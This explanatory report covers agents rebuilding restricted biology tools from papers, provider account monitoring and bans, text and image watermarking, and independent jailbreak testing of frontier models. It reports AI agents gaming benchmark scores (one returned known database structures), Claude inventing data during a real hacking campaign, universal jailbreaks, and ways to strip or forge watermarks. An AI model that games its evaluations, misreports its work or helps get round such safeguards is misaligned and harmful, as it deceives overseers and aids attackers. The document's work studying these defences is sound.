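Biologists who build specialised AI tools sometimes describe their methods in a paper but keep the code and weights private. They may want to sell the tool or prevent misuse. Either way, the restriction fails if someone can rebuild the tool from the description, and software agents that write and run code may make this much easier. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (26 October 2026) introduces a study in which AISI and SecureBio tested this possibility.

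Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBAIT*, chose three tools:

- ProteinMPNN, from 2022, proposes protein sequences that should fold into a given shape.
- RFdiffusion3, from 2025, generates new protein structures and is the most complex of the three.
- CMD is the researchers' label for a commercial tool that designs molecules. Its methods are public, but its code and weights are not.

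They gave each coding agent training data, 12 hours on one modest graphics processor, and either the abstract of the tool's paper or the full paper. The agents had no internet access. Two ran on closed models (Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two on open-weight models (Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T). Each made three attempts under each condition, for 72 attempts in total. They then tested the rebuilt tools on a separate computer and expressed each score as a percentage of the original tool's score.

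The averages with the full paper were as follows, with the abstract-only averages in brackets:

| Agent | CMD | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7% (101.6%) | 109.5% (101.0%) | 22.8% (19.6%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5% (100.8%) | 90.5% (82.1%) | Looked up known structures |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2% (100.7%) | 92.0% (87.1%) | 0% (0%) |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 99.9% (100.5%) | 76.7% (67.9%) | 18.2% (2.1%) |

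Attempts cost an average of $12.73 for CMD, $19.22 for ProteinMPNN and $31.24 for RFdiffusion3, including the agent's own computing. Ten failed attempts at ProteinMPNN would therefore cost less than $200.

Agents could score above 100% without building a better tool, because they optimised for the measure used in scoring, which the original developers had little reason to do. For ProteinMPNN, that measure was how closely the proposed sequences matched natural ones.

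No agent clearly rebuilt RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100% by returning structures from a public database, and 86% to 98% of its results were near-copies. Claude Opus 5 had two runs near 60%, but almost none of the proteins in those runs contained a beta sheet, one of the two main building patterns in natural proteins. Too little computing may explain part of the failure. When the researchers ran RFdiffusion3's original training code for the same 12 hours, it scored 0%. The same check on ProteinMPNN gave 89%, less than Claude Opus 5 scored working from the abstract alone.

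The agents may also have memorized ProteinMPNN during training, since its code has been public for years. Another language model reviewed the transcripts and flagged signs of recall in 17 of the 24 ProteinMPNN attempts, but in only three of the 24 for CMD. This makes CMD the most relevant case for restricted tools, but it also had the easiest test. The score was the share of generated molecules that were chemically valid, and every agent came close to the maximum. A chemically valid molecule may be neither a useful drug nor a dangerous poison, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues acknowledge that validity doesn't establish biological activity.

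The study is therefore good evidence that agents can cheaply rebuild selected functions of simpler tools, but weak evidence about the tools governments would most want to restrict. Withholding code probably protects a simple tool less than it used to. Publishing less detail may not help much either. Access to the full paper raised the average ProteinMPNN score from 84.5% to 92.2% but made no clear difference for the other tools.

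Safeguards on the coding agents would stop only some of these attempts. In the study, Claude Fable 5 refused the task, but Kimi K3, which anyone can download, reached 97.7% on its best ProteinMPNN run. Training data may be easier to control. The researchers gave every agent the data it needed, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that restricting access to data deserves more research. Such restrictions could work for new laboratory measurements that a developer hasn't yet published, but they would do little for viral protein sequences already in public databases.

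## Monitoring accounts and acting on misuse

An identity check happens before a user has done anything, and most chatbot users never go through one. Providers therefore also record account activity and search the records for signs of misuse. A monitoring team can review weeks of activity, while a classifier has to judge an exchange within moments. When the team finds misuse, it usually closes the account.

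Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a hacking campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used the programming tool Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

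By then the group had broken into a handful of its targets. It had extracted login details, system configurations and sensitive operational data, and Anthropic found signs that it had handed lasting access to other teams. Closing the group's Claude accounts couldn't undo any of this, so the victims needed to know. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the human operator for 5 to 20 minutes.

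Anthropic says the attack's sustained nature eventually led to its detection. The company first saw only suspicious activity, and recognised a campaign after investigating further. It gives no start date, so nobody outside the company knows how long detection took. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says that the hackers took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday, so detection probably took more than a few days.

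The company then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned the accounts involved as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers for hacking and began prototyping systems meant to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

Outside experts questioned how new and autonomous the attack was. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that the attackers used off-the-shelf techniques that existing tools detect. He also complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces (such as internet addresses) that other organisations can look for on their own networks. Dan Tentler, cofounder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Jen Easterly, a former head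 of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks, but wrote that outsiders still couldn't tell which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had to intervene.

Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately. He conceded that people had done the hardest part, building the software framework around Claude, but thought the same work would otherwise have needed a team of about ten. Anthropic reports that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. CyberScoop's article gives 30 as the number of organisations breached, but Anthropic's figure is for organisations targeted.

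Most of these doubts are about Claude's contribution to the attack, but they also limit what we can learn from the case about monitoring. Without logs or a start date, outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic could have acted earlier.

### From an automatic flag to a closed account

Providers publish few details of their procedures, which differ, but the process generally runs like this:

1. Software scores conversations for signs of misuse. It can also use signs outside the text, such as a rate of requests that no human could type. GTG-1002 reached several operations per second.
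2. The provider groups flagged conversations with others from the same account, then looks for related accounts, which may share tools, internet addresses or wording.
3. Investigators read the material and look for an innocent explanation. They may use a model to help, as Anthropic did with the large volume of data from GTG-1002.
4. The provider closes the accounts or takes a milder step.
5. It notifies victims, the authorities and sometimes other companies.
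6. It adds what it learned to its automatic flags and watches for the same people coming back.

Grouping requests by account can reveal harm that is spread over many innocent-looking requests. A scam centre might ask for a translated love letter, a biography of a stockbroker and a spreadsheet to track payments. Many people have honest reasons to make any one of these requests, but an account that makes all three for forty different "customers" is much more suspicious.

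The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of leading models, notes that monitoring over time can also identify someone who is systematically collecting information for a biological weapon, even if no single prompt triggers a filter. It says that some of its members, but not all, include this safeguard in their published safety frameworks. It also warns that people can spread their requests across accounts, in which case the provider has to link the accounts to see the pattern.

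Milder steps than a ban do less harm when applied by mistake. Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests* describes OpenAI's graded response to requests for child sexual abuse material. ChatGPT ends the conversation and shows a warning. OpenAI may also temporarily suspend the account, and if it does, it emails the user an explanation and an appeal link. Permanent closure requires a separate review. These rules cover personal accounts on the web and mobile apps, but not business accounts or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

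The Frontier Model Forum also mentions an experimental alternative, in which the provider secretly slows its answers to a suspected user or makes them less useful. This avoids alerting an attacker, but legitimate users who are suspected by mistake won't be told. Fable 5's unseen safeguard against building competing models has the same drawback.

### A hundred malicious conversations in 100 million

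As with classifiers, most alarms are false because misuse is rare, but a second check can greatly reduce the number that people have to review. Suppose a provider handles 100 million conversations, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector flags 95% of the malicious ones and 0.1% of the rest. A second check on the flagged conversations keeps 90% of the malicious ones and 1% of the false alarms. The last column assumes that a person needs 15 minutes to review a case.

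| Stage | Malicious | Harmless | Share malicious | Time to review everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 99,999,900 | 0.0001% | Impossible |
| After the detector | 95 | About 100,000 | 0.1% | 25,000 hours |
| After the second check | About 86 | About 1,000 | 8% | 270 hours |

The second check makes human review practical, because seven people could now read the cases in a week. But about twelve of every thirteen cases would still be harmless. If the reviewers recognised 90% of the real cases and misjudged 5% of the harmless ones, they would act on about 77 malicious conversations and 50 harmless ones, so roughly two in five bans would be wrong.

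If the second check relied on much the same cues as the detector, it might keep 10% of the false alarms instead of 1%, and the reviewers would have 10,000 harmless cases to read.

Counting flags per account can greatly reduce the number of innocent accounts a provider investigates. Suppose the same traffic comes from 5 million accounts with 20 conversations each, and attackers own five of the accounts. Their requests look so ordinary that the detector now catches only 20% of them, with the same false positive rate of 0.1%. If the provider investigates every account with at least one flag, it will almost certainly find all five attackers, but it will also investigate about 99,000 innocent accounts. If it waits for three flags, it will find about four of the five attackers and investigate only about six innocent accounts.

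This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, but in practice they aren't. A security tester or virologist may trigger the detector every day, so the real number of innocent accounts would be much higher than six, and many would belong to people with a professional reason to ask. *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*, an article on a Vietnamese news site, describes a possible example. A security researcher said OpenAI had disabled their account for "Cyber Abuse" after they posted about gaining administrator control of a Samsung television. The researcher denied using OpenAI's products to find or exploit flaws, and OpenAI hadn't confirmed what led to the flag by 28 October 2026.

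Other users say they got no explanation. The Russian technology site iXBT collected complaints in *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения* (2026), some of them from subscribers who pay $200 a month. One user said OpenAI had banned them over a supposed link to an account it had closed earlier, and had rejected their appeal in about an hour. Another said two appeals had failed within minutes. Nobody has verified these complaints, and OpenAI hasn't said how many people the bans affected or how many were mistakes. But if OpenAI did reject appeals within minutes, it's unlikely that a person read weeks of conversations first.

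### Why the ban usually comes late

Waiting for more evidence protects innocent users but gives attackers more time. In the example above, an attacker's first flag would come on average at the fifth conversation and the third flag at the fifteenth. Human review then adds hours or days.

Attackers can do a lot in that time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, who went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, they spent roughly three weeks attacking other organisations with an AI key stolen from a victim. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Stolen keys make monitoring harder because the activity appears in the provider's records as that of the honest customer who owns the key.

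A provider may also have a reason to delay closing a suspicious account, since closing it can warn the rest of a group before investigators have found the other accounts or identified the victims. Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts as it identified them, which limited further damage but risked alerting the operators.

Acting late still helps when the harm builds slowly. A romance scam may need weeks of messages before the victim pays, so a ban in the second week can prevent most of the loss. But an attacker who has already stolen a database or obtained instructions for a weapon keeps them after a ban, so monitoring can't replace safeguards that block dangerous answers.

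### What developers reported in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from fraud and surveillance to weapons development. A suspected Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and used AI to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about fifty organisations. The hacktivist who used stolen keys took about 140,000 records, some with people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. Anthropic concludes that GTG-1002's way of operating has spread to every class of attacker it investigated.

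The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026) reported the first zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that the group believed criminals had developed with AI. Google inferred this from the code, which had textbook formatting and an invented severity score. The criminals were planning a mass attack, which Google may have prevented by working with the software's maker. Google doesn't think they used its own model, Gemini, so monitoring Gemini accounts would probably not have uncovered the plan.

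OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of accounts, probably Chinese, used to write social media posts blaming data centres for high electricity prices and attacking US tariffs. Most of the posts got little or no engagement.

These reports seem more alarming than OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), which concluded that attackers were using AI to speed up existing methods and weren't gaining new offensive abilities from its models. Better models could explain part of the difference, since Google Threat Intelligence Group was still describing productivity gains in February 2026, three months before it reported the zero-day. The choice of cases also matters, because Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel ones, which aren't typical. The reports are therefore weak evidence of how often attackers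 do these things, though they are good evidence that attackers now can.

They also leave out everyone who avoided detection or used a model that no provider monitors. OpenAI notes that a Chinese strategy for covert online operations favours open-weight models that the operators run themselves. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that state hackers who wanted to stay hidden would probably not choose Claude, and she suspected that GTG-1002 wanted publicity. Anthropic found no hacking misuse of its Fable or Mythos models, which could mean that the models' stricter safeguards deter attackers, or that attackers hide better when they use these models.

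### Why the number of bans says little

OpenAI began publishing threat reports in February 2024 and had disrupted and reported over 40 networks by October 2025. It also acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week just for attempts to copy its models, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

These counts measure how much work a provider does. A rise could come from better detection, more misuse or more mistakes, and nobody knows how many malicious accounts the provider missed. A ban may also do little to stop an attacker. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that attackers use automated registration to replace accounts as they lose them. If a criminal loses 1,000 accounts and opens another 1,000 the same day, the provider can report 1,000 bans even though the criminal still has access.

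Counting networks instead of accounts partly solves this, but it gives very different operations equal weight. OpenAI rates influence operations by how far they spread beyond their own accounts. It put the June operation attacking US tariffs in Category 1, the lowest level. In October it rated a Russian operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America whose staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write internal reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them use it for campaign material. The ban may therefore have disrupted their internal reporting more than the campaign itself.

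A provider would learn more by having authorised testers run simulated campaigns on its service. It could measure what share of the campaigns its staff caught, how much the testers achieved before being caught, and how soon they could return with new accounts. It should also publish how many bans it reverses on appeal, although a poor appeals process would leave some mistaken bans uncounted. OpenAI already runs tests of this kind on a related safeguard. In one internal test, automated attacks recovered GPT-6 Astra's hidden reasoning from an earlier request 54% of the time, but succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra only 0.2% of the time. These figures measure how well the models resist such attacks, not how well OpenAI finds the accounts behind them.

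### Sharing findings between companies

A single provider often sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that attackers seldom stick to one platform and sometimes use different AI models for different stages of their work. A scammer might write messages with one company's chatbot, generate photographs with another's and contact victims through a messaging app. The app's owner is the most likely of the three companies to receive victims' complaints.

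OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that used ChatGPT for romance, investment and gambling scams. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, then passed further signals to other companies and the authorities. Without the lead, OpenAI would have had to notice the scam from messages that may have looked much like ordinary flirting or sales talk.

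Companies have to decide how much to publish. Public indicators help small organisations that have no private agreement with an AI company, but attackers can also use them to see which addresses and tools to abandon. Anthropic shared GTG-1002's indicators only in private, but its September 2026 report lists indicators, such as internet addresses and malware names, for several groups. This partly addresses Beaumont's complaint. Outsiders can also compare part of the Russian espionage case with Microsoft's July report on the same method of stealing data and delivering malware.

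The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could also share information about possible misuse outside the AI industry, with firms that make DNA to order, which could use it to improve their screening of orders and customers.

Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly bans a security researcher and passes on their email address, other providers may ban them without seeing the evidence. Companies can reduce this risk by sharing technical traces instead of names, and by treating another company's report as a reason to investigate, as OpenAI did with WhatsApp's lead.

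### What monitoring costs in privacy

To look for patterns over weeks, a provider has to store weeks of conversations, including those in which people ask about an illness, a divorce or a government they fear. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that it's difficult to detect abuse accurately without violating privacy or flagging harmless research.

The threat reports give some idea of how much investigators can find out. Anthropic established what two of the Chinese-speaking hackers were studying, where one of them had interned and which company was interviewing that person for a job. OpenAI's investigators read work reports that the Chinese influence operators had uploaded for editing. Few people would object to this in cases of espionage, but the provider also stores other users' conversations, and in the worked example its reviewers would read about 1,000 harmless conversations to find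 86 malicious ones.

Stored conversations create further risks, because they can be stolen or governments can demand them. A mistaken report to the police may also do lasting damage, whereas a provider can restore an account it closed by mistake.

Privacy-preserving analysis reduces how much of users' conversations staff have to read. For example, software could remove names and contact details, have a model summarise each conversation in a sentence, and group similar summaries. Staff might then learn that 4,000 conversations in a week involved fake investment websites, without reading any of them. They would open the full text only for accounts that exceeded a set threshold. The provider could log each time they did so and delete unflagged conversations after a fixed period.

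This works better for common misuse than for rare misuse. The software has to hide small groups, because a group of three conversations could identify someone. If it hid every group with fewer than 1,000 conversations, all 100 malicious conversations in the worked example would stay hidden, even if they were nearly identical. A lower threshold would reveal more attacks but protect fewer people's privacy. Summaries can also omit the detail that distinguishes a security test from a burglary, so investigators would still need the original text to close an account fairly.

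## Watermarks and provenance records for generated content

Closing an account doesn't affect the pictures, recordings and messages its owner has already made. The European Commission lists fraud, impersonation and consumer deception among the risks of generated content. A fraudster can clone a manager's voice today and play the recording to the accounts department next month. The employee who hears it can't see the request that produced it, so any safeguard at that point has to be one the employee can check using the recording itself.

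Labels do less against sexual deepfakes than against fraud, because a sexual deepfake can humiliate its victim even if every viewer knows it is fake. A hidden mark may still help a platform find copies, or help investigators identify which company's tool made the image.

### Watermarks, provenance records and detectors

A watermark is built into the content itself, for example through slight changes to pixels, sound frequencies or word choice, so it remains when someone copies or renames the file.

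A provenance record is attached to a file and states its origin. The most common standard is C2PA, which an industry coalition developed. The program that makes a picture computes a hash (a short fingerprint of the file) and signs the hash and the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if somebody has altered the picture or changed "generated" to "photographed" in the record. But anyone can delete the record, and a screenshot doesn't include it. A valid signature proves who signed the picture and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the picture shows a real event.

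A detector is a classifier that looks for statistical traces of generation, so it can work on content without a watermark or provenance record. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) point out that detectors do poorly on text unlike their training data and may wrongly flag writing by non-native speakers more often. Detectors also rely on differences between human and machine writing, which may shrink as models improve.

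Providers could instead keep a copy of everything their models write and search it for matches. This would mean storing every conversation, which would raise the same privacy problems as account monitoring.

### How a green list marks text

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software then picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. The "green list" watermark changes this choice:

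1. The software combines the preceding text with a secret key to seed a random number generator.
2. The generator puts part of the vocabulary, say 25%, on a green list. The list is different for each new context.
3. The software adds a small amount δ to the model's score for every green token, which multiplies its odds against any token off the list by e^δ. If green tokens started with 25% of the probability, a δ of 0.9 would raise their share to about 45%.

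Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens, without needing the model or the prompt. In a text of 200 tokens, about 50 should be green by chance. If 90 are green, then

z = (90 − 50) / √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 6.5

The count is 6.5 standard deviations above the count expected by chance. An unmarked text would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of scoring this high. With only 50 tokens and the same 45% share, the count would be about 3.3 standard deviations above chance, which is too weak as evidence for a platform that checks millions of messages.

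Favouring green tokens sometimes makes the model choose a worse word. A larger δ makes the watermark easier to detect but lowers the quality of the writing more.

### SynthID's tournament

Google DeepMind's SynthID marks images, sound, video and text. The text version, SynthID-Text, replaces the green list with a knockout tournament, which works as follows for each token:

1. The software combines the last four tokens with a secret key to make a seed.
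2. The seed assigns every token in the vocabulary a random 0 or 1 for each round.
3. The software draws candidates using the model's own probabilities. Three rounds need eight candidates, some of which may be the same token.
4. The candidates meet in pairs. A 1 beats a 0, and a coin toss settles ties. The winners go on to the next round, which uses new 0s and 1s, and the last one left becomes the next token in the text.

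The detector averages these values over the whole text:

Score(x) = (1/mT) · Σ g_ℓ(x_t, r_t), summed over tokens t = 1 to T and rounds ℓ = 1 to m

Here g_ℓ is the 0 or 1 that the seed r_t assigns to token x_t in round ℓ. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Ordinary text averages about 0.5, and marked text scores higher. When the first round compares two different tokens, the winner has a 1 three-quarters of the time, because it has a 0 only if both tokens do.

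The tournament leaves no mark when both candidates are the same word, as when "Paris" is the only sensible answer. Detection therefore works better on long, open-ended text than on short factual answers. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can have the same effect, so text from better models may be harder to mark.

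Unlike the green list, the tournament needn't distort the model's choices. The random values are equally likely to favour either candidate in a pair, so each token keeps its original probability when averaged over all possible seeds. Matches with more than two candidates strengthen the watermark but no longer preserve these probabilities.

### The live test on Gemini

Google sent a random share of queries to a watermarked version of its Gemini chatbot and an equal number to an unwatermarked version. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. These rates were shares of the feedback users gave, and most users probably gave none, so the comparison probably rests on fewer than 20 million judgements. In a smaller test, people compared watermarked and unwatermarked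 answers to 3,000 questions and showed no significant preference on any of five measures of quality.

The watermark also needs little computation. With 30 rounds, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's time per token from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds, or 0.57%. A green-list method added 0.28%.

This is strong evidence that a company can watermark a popular chatbot without annoying its users, but it doesn't show how well the mark can be detected. Dathathri and colleagues tested detection on open models with up to 7 billion parameters. At a false positive rate of 1%, SynthID-Text caught more marked text of a given length than the best earlier method that also preserved quality. But 1% is a high rate for accusing people, since a university that checked 10,000 honest essays would wrongly flag about 100 of them. The detector can decline to judge uncertain cases, which reduces errors but leaves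 some texts undecided.

### Editing, paraphrase and forgery

In their 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues conclude that fairly simple processing can remove, forge or degrade watermarks and provenance signals, and that defences lag behind attackers who adapt to them. They also cite a method that keeps an image's origin verifiable after compression and some kinds of editing. According to Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026), a Hungarian news report, image watermarks such as SynthID's survive cropping, resizing, compression and screenshots. Ordinary users do all of these things to pictures, and a mark that survives them may still fail against someone trying to destroy it.

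Text marks are more fragile. According to Infostart, the pattern practically disappears if someone translates a text into another language and back, or has an open model on their own computer rewrite it. In the green-list example, if rewriting destroys the pattern in half of the 200 tokens, the expected green count falls from 90 to 70 and z falls to 3.3. If it destroys four-fifths of the pattern, the count falls to 58 and z to 1.3, which could easily be chance. Greater length partly makes up for the loss, and an 800-token text with half its pattern destroyed would still have a z of 6.5. In SynthID-Text, changing one token can disturb five, because the seeds for the next four depend on it.

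Dathathri and colleagues accept that paraphrasing weakens the watermark, but note that it usually changes the text significantly. This would deter someone who needs the exact wording, but not a scammer, who only needs the message to remain persuasive. Tests should therefore measure the quality of the edited text as well as the detection rate, as *Vaporizer* (2026) does for SynthID-Text after word swaps, deletions and synonym replacement.

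Forgers instead try to make genuine content look generated. A politician caught misbehaving on camera, for example, might want the recording to carry an AI watermark. An attacker with enough watermarked text may be able to work out which words the key makes more likely and imitate the pattern. For a photograph, asking an AI editing tool for a trivial change may be enough. The tool correctly marks the picture as altered, but viewers may conclude that the whole event was invented.

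Signed records are harder to forge because the forger needs the signer's secret key. But a forger can delete the record and sign a new one with a different key, so whoever checks the file also has to decide which signers to trust.

### Models that never add the mark

SynthID-Text changes only the software that picks the tokens, not the model's weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model controls that software and can remove the watermarking step. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that watermarking is difficult to enforce on such models. A developer could try to train the watermark into the weights, but users could then try to fine-tune it away, as they do with refusals.

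Bengio and colleagues describe a related technique that hides an identifying pattern in a model's weights. This can help investigators show that an altered model came from a particular original, but someone who receives a forged photograph can't use it to find out where the picture came from.

A single good model without a watermark makes watermarks on other models' text less effective, because people can use it to rewrite that text. Many people who make sexual deepfakes already use altered open-weight generators, whose output may have no watermark to remove.

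### How widely companies use marks

Several platforms labelled AI content before any law required it. TikTok claims to have tagged more than 3 billion videos, including videos whose creators disclosed the AI themselves (Hamit, 2026, *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*). Meta adds an "AI Info" label on Facebook and Instagram when it detects an industry-standard signal or a user discloses the use of AI. A forger can avoid this label by removing the signal and disclosing nothing.

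Bengio and colleagues found in 2025 that developers still applied watermarks and provenance records inconsistently. They also cite a study in which AI companies kept their voluntary promises on provenance, including watermarking, better than any of their other voluntary promises.

Watermarks and provenance records miss many generated pictures when only some tools and platforms use them. For example, a platform might host 1,000 pictures, half of them generated. If 70% of the generated pictures come from tools that add marks, 80% of those marks survive, and the platform can read half of the surviving marks, it will label 140 pictures. Of the 860 unlabelled pictures, 360 (42%) will be generated. A missing label is therefore very weak evidence that a picture is real, especially as fraudsters can choose tools that add no marks. Google DeepMind (2024) itself said that SynthID "isn't a silver bullet".

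### The EU's marking duty at the end of 2026

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video to mark the output so that software can identify it as generated or altered. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems, and Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) confirms that the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December. The duty also covers companies outside the EU if people use the output there. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

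It is too early to judge compliance. Medianews' *Od 2 grudnia starsze generatory AI też muszą znakować treści* (2026), a Polish trade report, says that Poland's regulator could inspect and fine companies only from 28 October. The marking requirement doesn't cover source code, spelling correction, minor cropping or content made before August.

Companies can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Those that don't sign have to prove their own measures are adequate. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission (2026), and 103 of them had signed the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The number of signatories is a poor measure of how much generated content is marked, because those who signed the providers' section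 also include Barcelona's provincial council and the airline Lufthansa.

Signatories normally have to use at least two techniques together, such as signed metadata and a watermark. Free-form text needs only a watermark because it can't carry metadata. Medianews reports that texts under 200 tokens, or about 150 words, don't need a watermark. This exemption makes statistical sense because short texts contain too little evidence of a watermark, but it also covers the typical scam message.

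IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, argues that C2PA is the only technology that meets the code's terms for metadata, and that no technique yet meets all four of the law's criteria. Fact-checkers still have to upload a picture to each company's detection tool in turn. The code's signatories have promised to fix this by 2 February 2027, either by directing each query to the right tool or by adding a readable sign to the content that identifies the tool. Several governments have jointly funded research on synthetic content.

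Signatories also have to offer free detection tools, but the law firm PLMJ notes that the code restricts less reliable methods, including watermark detection in free-form text, to specialists. This restriction should reduce false accusations by people who misread a score. It also makes it harder for attackers to keep editing a text until the detector no longer finds the mark.

Businesses and other professional users have a separate duty to label deepfakes visibly, which fraudsters will ignore. Since 2 December, the EU has also banned using AI to make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also applies to providers if such material is a system's purpose, or a foreseeable and repeatable result that they have not taken adequate measures to prevent.

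## How well safeguards hold up in independent tests

Developers ran or paid for most of the tests of refusal training and classifiers described so far, and decided which results to publish. Outside testers have less reason to be lenient, though they usually depend on the developer for access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs one of the largest outside programmes. It had tested more than 30 leading models by December 2025, but until then had shared its results mostly with the companies and within government, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

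### How AISI tests a safeguard

AISI's red team looks for universal jailbreaks that get a model to give answers its developer's policy forbids. A jailbreak doesn't count if it makes the model comply but ruins its answers.

Companies can give AISI much more access than an ordinary attacker gets. In its system card for GPT-5.6 (2026), OpenAI says it gave AISI the exact wording of its safety policy, the written reasoning of the model that monitors exchanges, and live feedback on how the classifiers labelled each message. An outsider sees only that the model has refused or stopped. This access helps testers find flaws quickly, so it probably makes a safeguard look weaker than it would be against an equally skilled outsider. But real attackers can keep trying for months after a test ends.

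AISI reports the flaws it finds to the company, which tries to fix them. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told the New York Times that companies "actually strengthen their system with us" (republished in The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so a company with poor safeguards could presumably decline to take part.

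### Ten minutes and seven hours

By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but finding them had come to take longer. For biology safeguards, the time needed rose about 40-fold between two of those systems, from ten minutes to over seven hours.

The expert in the ten-minute test found and applied a vulnerability that was already public, while the seven-hour test required a new jailbreak. The 40-fold rise therefore partly reflects the extra time needed to invent an attack. An expert might have broken into the later system in minutes too if the new jailbreak had already been public. Still, forcing an expert to invent an attack is real progress, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours.

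AISI also cautions that this comparison measured whether the models complied, not whether their answers were accurate or whether a novice could have used them.

Progress was much more limited outside biology. AISI's testers often found it far easier to break the same model's safeguards on other subjects. Some recent systems could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, and some models answered malicious requests without a jailbreak. AISI gives two reasons for the differences between subjects. Developers may build an extra classifier for one subject only, and a subject with few harmless uses is easier to block without annoying honest customers. The second reason suggests that biology results are a poor guide to how well safeguards prevent fraud or hacking.

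More capable models don't reliably have better safeguards. AISI compared models' scores on the GPQA science questions with how well they resisted attacks collected in a public competition. The R² was 0.097, so differences in GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it can interpret disguised requests that a weaker classifier used alongside it cannot. AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into building and testing its defences.

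### AISI's results in 2026

In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The New York Times reported in May that the red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

That summer, AISI tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds, and OpenAI repaired the safeguards between them. In every round, the testers found universal jailbreaks for hacking, often within hours. Some of these let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding flaws in software and writing exploits. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak before launch, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

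These jailbreaks also appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI found the same in its own automated search, which used over 700,000 GPU hours. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of tasks in a hacking benchmark under the best jailbreak, compared with 83.6% without it. This gives developers less reason to hope that a jailbreak will make a model less useful to the attacker. Earlier evidence had supported that hope, because the attacks Anthropic tried on Claude Opus 4 greatly lowered its science scores. With the safeguards on, OpenAI's best jailbreak succeeded 10% of the time at first and never after repairs, but this measures protection against only one known attack.

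Safeguards on the leading models give defenders time to adapt, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer". In hacking, the buffer seems to be shrinking. AISI estimated in mid-2026 that recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four developers

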